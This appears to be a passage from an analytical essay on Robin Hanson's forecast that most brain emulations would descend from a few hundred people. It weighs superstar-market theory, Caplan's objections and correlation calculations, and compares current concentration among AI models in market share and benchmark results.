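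If an em defected successfully, its clan would lose its premium, but the defector's copies would still descend from the same human. The dispute over contracts is therefore about how much ems and clans would earn, and most ems could come from a few hundred people whichever side is right.

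## How far superstar markets support the forecast

### Copying the performer

An em is a copy of the performer, so unlike a recording, it can respond to each buyer separately, such as by asking a client a question or noticing that a patient is bleeding. If a surgeon performs 300 operations a year, ten copies of her with suitable robot bodies could do all 3,000 that her city needs. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* gives the example of a company with a thousand openings for programmers that finds one brilliant, hard-working person and copies her a thousand times.

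Each extra em costs about as much to run as the last. This is Rosen's limiting case, where the best seller can serve everyone, so Hanson's forecast can apply even to occupations that have no superstars today. Koenig found that television did not benefit physicians, but this is not evidence for or against the forecast, because television did not copy physicians. No superstar market has ever involved copies of a worker who can learn, so extending the forecast to these occupations depends on theory alone.

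Learning on the job would also hold back the best workers in a way that has no parallel in the market for recordings. Hanson told a reader at Econlib that in many jobs workers learn useful things over time about customers, tools and suppliers. A company whose accountant has kept its books for ten years would be unlikely to switch to a new one who is generally 3 percent better. This would slow the best clan's spread more than it would limit its eventual share of jobs, because new jobs have no incumbent. If the number of jobs grew as fast as the economy, which Hanson expects to double every month, half of all jobs would be less than a month old.

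### Finding the best people

Success is partly luck, as the music experiment showed, so the most successful people today may not be the most productive. The problem would be worst at the start, because Hanson expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers and the scans to destroy their brains. Employers would have little to judge them by except those careers.

Employers can test a scanned worker by running many copies, which is impossible with human careers. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, where Hanson also teaches, suggests making a few dozen copies, giving them powerful incentives and seeing what they accomplish. A few dozen might be too few to detect a small lead, but employers could easily make more. Suppose luck makes results vary by about 20 percent from one copy to the next, and one candidate is truly 3 percent better than another. An employer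 would need about 360 copies of each before the expected gap was twice its standard error.

In a comment on Caplan's post, Peter McCluskey objected that such trials are informative only if tasks are fairly uniform and stay so for a long time as ems experience it. He estimated that if a human owner checked on workers once a day, ordinary ems would experience three or four years between checks. Other ems could do the checking at the same speed, which would remove the long gaps but not the need for uniform tasks. A trial can show who drafts contracts best, but it is much less useful for choosing who should found a company or lead research in a new field. In those jobs, reputation might continue to determine who gets copied.

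A trial also cannot find someone whom nobody has scanned. But a poor search would mostly lower the quality of the winners rather than increase their number. The table extends Hanson's calculation about the best of ten billion people to smaller groups chosen at random, keeping σ at 0.235. The figures for smaller groups are illustrative and do not come from Hanson.

| People to choose from | Productivity of the best, compared with the best of ten billion | Lead over the second-best |
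|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 100% | 3.5% |
| 100 million | 84% | 4.1% |
| 1 million | 69% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 7.0% |

The gaps between the best candidates are wider in a small group, so a careless search that considered few people would leave the leading clan further ahead of its nearest rival.

### Caplan's docile workers

Caplan thinks Hanson is wrong about which people employers would want. At Econlib, he asks why ems wouldn't mostly be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. Humans would at first control which brains were copied, and he expects them to feel little sympathy for ems. He concludes that a large majority of ems would in effect be slaves. If he is right, much of Hanson's picture of em society is wrong. In *Hanson's Predictions*, published on Bet On It, Caplan also doubts that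 such ems would form clans, since they would belong to their owners' teams.

Hanson also expects ems to be workaholics, and more conscientious and agreeable than people today, so the two economists disagree partly about degree. More importantly, Caplan's objection barely changes the number of source humans. It starts from Hanson's claim that employers would copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity. An employer who ranks workers by obedience as well as skill would still copy whoever ranks highest. Suppose one person in ten thousand is docile enough, and that docility is unrelated to skill. A million of the world's ten billion people would qualify, and the best of a million leads the next by almost 5 percent. Most ems could still descend from a few hundred people, even if each person's descendants shared no organization or loyalty.

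Talent would matter less in a job that required little besides obedience, because millions of people might do it equally well. Employers would still save money by reusing an em that was already scanned and trained. A few people could therefore supply most of the workers, but who they were would depend more on chance.

### How many kinds of job

Rosen's theory predicts few winners in each job type and says nothing about the total. If there are J job types, w clans share each one, and the average clan works in b of them, the number of clans is

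J × w ÷ b

With 1,000 job types and three clans in each, 300 clans would be enough only if the average clan worked in ten job types. Job types that employ few workers hardly matter, because the forecast is about most ems. But it still requires an estimate of how many job types the average clan would work in, and today's superstars offer little help with that because a star singer has no time to be a star surgeon as well.

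At one extreme, a single ability would decide who got every job, and one clan could win them all. John von Neumann, for example, did important work in mathematics, physics, computing and economics. If many copies of him each spent a few months of subjective time studying a different field, their clan might overtake the leading specialists in every field and need outsiders only for its initial capital.

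Comparative advantage is a common but weak objection to the forecast. It is the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some work to others. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from her legal work. But if the lawyer is an em, her employer can make another copy of her to do the typing, on the same hardware that the secretary's em would have needed.

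A more convincing objection is that von Neumann might not be the best at everything, even after training. A list of Hanson's views on Luke Muehlhauser's website includes the view that many distinct brain modules contribute to each task. If so, two tasks that share some modules would draw on related but different abilities.

The effect of even a small difference is large when there are billions of candidates. The following calculation is an illustration that neither Hanson nor Caplan makes. Suppose that ability at law and ability at engineering, both measured after training, follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.7. The best lawyer among ten billion people is about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean at law. That person's expected score at engineering is

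0.7 × 6.4 ≈ 4.5

standard deviations above the mean. This is an extraordinary score, but about 35,000 people would have a higher one. With σ at 0.235, the best engineer would be more than 50 percent more productive at engineering than the best lawyer. The chance that one person is the best at both is only about 1 in 200. Raising the correlation to 0.9 increases the chance to about 1 in 10. For any correlation below 1, it falls toward zero as the population grows.

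The result depends on the assumption that abilities follow bell curves. If general ability had a thicker tail than the skills specific to each job, one extraordinary person could lead in many fields. Abilities would also be more correlated between closely related jobs than between law and engineering, so one clan might well win a whole family of related jobs. But a single winner for the whole economy looks unlikely, and the number of winning clans could range from dozens to thousands, depending on how work divides into job types.

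Buyers' taste for variety could raise the number of people who are the source of most ems, as it raises the number of film stars. It would matter most for teachers, nurses and entertainers, whose personality is part of what people pay for. Hanson expects stronger competition to reduce product variety, while Caplan expects rich humans to demand more of it. Hanson's argument is stronger for ems' own purchases. He thinks an economy near subsistence would mostly produce computers, energy, cooling and other necessities, and few buyers of such goods care about the personality of the engineers who design them.

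Teams also add variety, because Hanson expects their members to have different sources of information and different ways of thinking. But a team of ten needs only ten clans, even if a firm copies the team a million times. Differences between teams would do more to raise the total number of clans. Caplan asks whether innovation would suffer if the innovators were so alike. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a related danger with AI systems. When many firms use copies of the same agent, they can all make the same mistake at once, so their errors do not cancel out. Each firm bears only part of the damage, so it could have good reason to hire from the best clan even when more clans would make the whole economy safer.

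Firms have a more selfish reason to hire from several clans. Hanson expects ems to trust members of their own clan more than people now trust an identical twin, and he thinks favoritism within clans would be a serious problem. A company would not want its accountants and auditors to be copies of the same person.

### Who may be copied

All of this assumes that employers can copy whomever they want, but some of the best people would refuse. If 99 percent of ten billion people refused, and refusal had nothing to do with ability, 100 million would remain. By the figures in the table, the best of them would be 16 percent less productive than the best of all ten billion and would have a slightly larger lead over the next best. Refusals would therefore change who the source humans were far more than how many there were.

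Ownership also matters, because the best clan can take a whole job type only if its owner keeps its price premium below its productivity lead. If the best em is 3 percent more productive than the runner-up but its owner charges 5 percent more, employers will choose the runner-up. Several clans might share the work if their owners misjudge this limit or prefer a high price to a large market.

A legal limit on copies could make the forecast wrong. The Slate Star Codex review puts the expected number of ems in the trillions. With one trillion ems and a limit of a million copies per source human, at least a million source humans would be needed. But the limit would be hard to enforce. Even if those people were divided equally among 1,000 job types, the thousandth-best person at each job would be about 25 percent less productive than the best, so employers everywhere would have a strong reason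 to break the limit. Any country that did not enforce it would attract business.

Early entry could protect weaker clans even without such a law. The first ems would have training, reputations and customers before better candidates were scanned, and a newcomer who was only a few percent more productive might never displace them. A much more productive newcomer would be harder to hold off. If the first thousand people scanned were no better than a random sample, the best of them would be less than half as productive as the best of ten billion. A small number of clans would dominate whether or not the early ones were displaced.

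### AI models as copyable workers

AI models are the nearest thing today to copyable workers, since a company can train a model once and then run as many copies as its computers allow. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, build an economic model on the difference that a person can apply their knowledge only during their own working hours, while an AI can apply its knowledge using all the available computing power at once.

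In an earlier draft of the paper, Ide and Talamàs assume that problems range evenly in difficulty from 0 to 1 and that a worker with knowledge z can solve every problem easier than z. Suppose an AI has knowledge of 0.8 and a person has 0.5. Working alone, the AI solves 80 percent of its problems and the person solves 50 percent. As long as computing power is scarce relative to its possible uses, firms bid up the rent for a unit of it to 0.8, the amount the AI produces with that unit. The person is still worth hiring at a lower wage, but an em with the same knowledge would not be, because it would produce only 0.5 with a unit of computing power that rents for 0.8. Better ems would therefore replace less able ones, even though less able people could keep working alongside copyable workers.

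Ide and Talamàs give every AI in their model the same knowledge, so the model cannot show whether one AI would win the market or several would share it. Data on actual use give a partial answer. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reports that people are increasingly choosing Google's Gemini. Figures from the research firm Sensor Tower, reported in 凤凰网科技's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), put ChatGPT at 46.4 percent of the market for AI assistants at the end of May, Gemini at 27.7 percent and Anthropic's Claude at 10.3 percent. The top three took 89 percent of the time people spent using assistants. Another firm, Graphite, counted visits to six chatbots instead of users and gave ChatGPT more than 81 percent in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Use is highly concentrated on either measure,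 but Graphite's figures suggest a single dominant product, while Sensor Tower's suggest three large ones.

Businesses that build AI into their own software spread their use more widely among models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models. No model led in every use, and the most popular one usually stayed on top for only a few months. Yet most firms that used several models gave one of them more than 90 percent of their work. This resembles Hanson's picture of a few clans in each occupation, with different clans leading in different occupations.

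OpenRouter is a small sample, and the mix of models used there changes. Nagle and Yue estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) that it handles just under 1 percent of the market for running models. In 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that open models, which anyone may download and run, consistently accounted for less than 30 percent of use there. A later snapshot from the investor Tomasz Tunguz put open models' share at 69.1 percent.

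Different AI models also score highest on tests in different fields. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 206 tasks from fields such as law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

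The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, at 65 percent. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including those two models' successors, which led Epoch's index of general ability. None met Epoch's standard for its employees. One organization's tasks are a narrow sample, but the result suggests that even the highest general score doesn't guarantee good work in a particular job.

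Market shares are a poorer guide to ems because they reflect price and distribution as well as ability. Google, for example, can offer Gemini to everyone who already uses its search engine or phones. Weaker AI models also keep customers partly because they are cheaper to run. Demirer and colleagues found that for many uses the best models did not seem to be worth their higher price. A less able em would cost as much to run as the best one, so it could find it harder to compete than a weaker AI model does.

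The number of leading AI models is an even weaker guide to the number of source humans. A model learns from the writing of millions of people rather than copying one person's mind, and its developer can keep retraining it, whereas Hanson assumes that nobody could improve an em's mind beyond a limited set of tweaks. Only a few companies can afford to train the strongest models, while ems would come from a population of billions. If two candidates compete for two jobs, and ability at one job has a correlation of 0.7 with ability at the other, the candidate who is better at the first job is also better at the second about 75 percent of the time. With ten billion candidates, the same person is best at both only about 0.5 percent of the time. A handful of companies could therefore lead in almost every kind of AI work even if ems doing the same work would descend from hundreds of different people.
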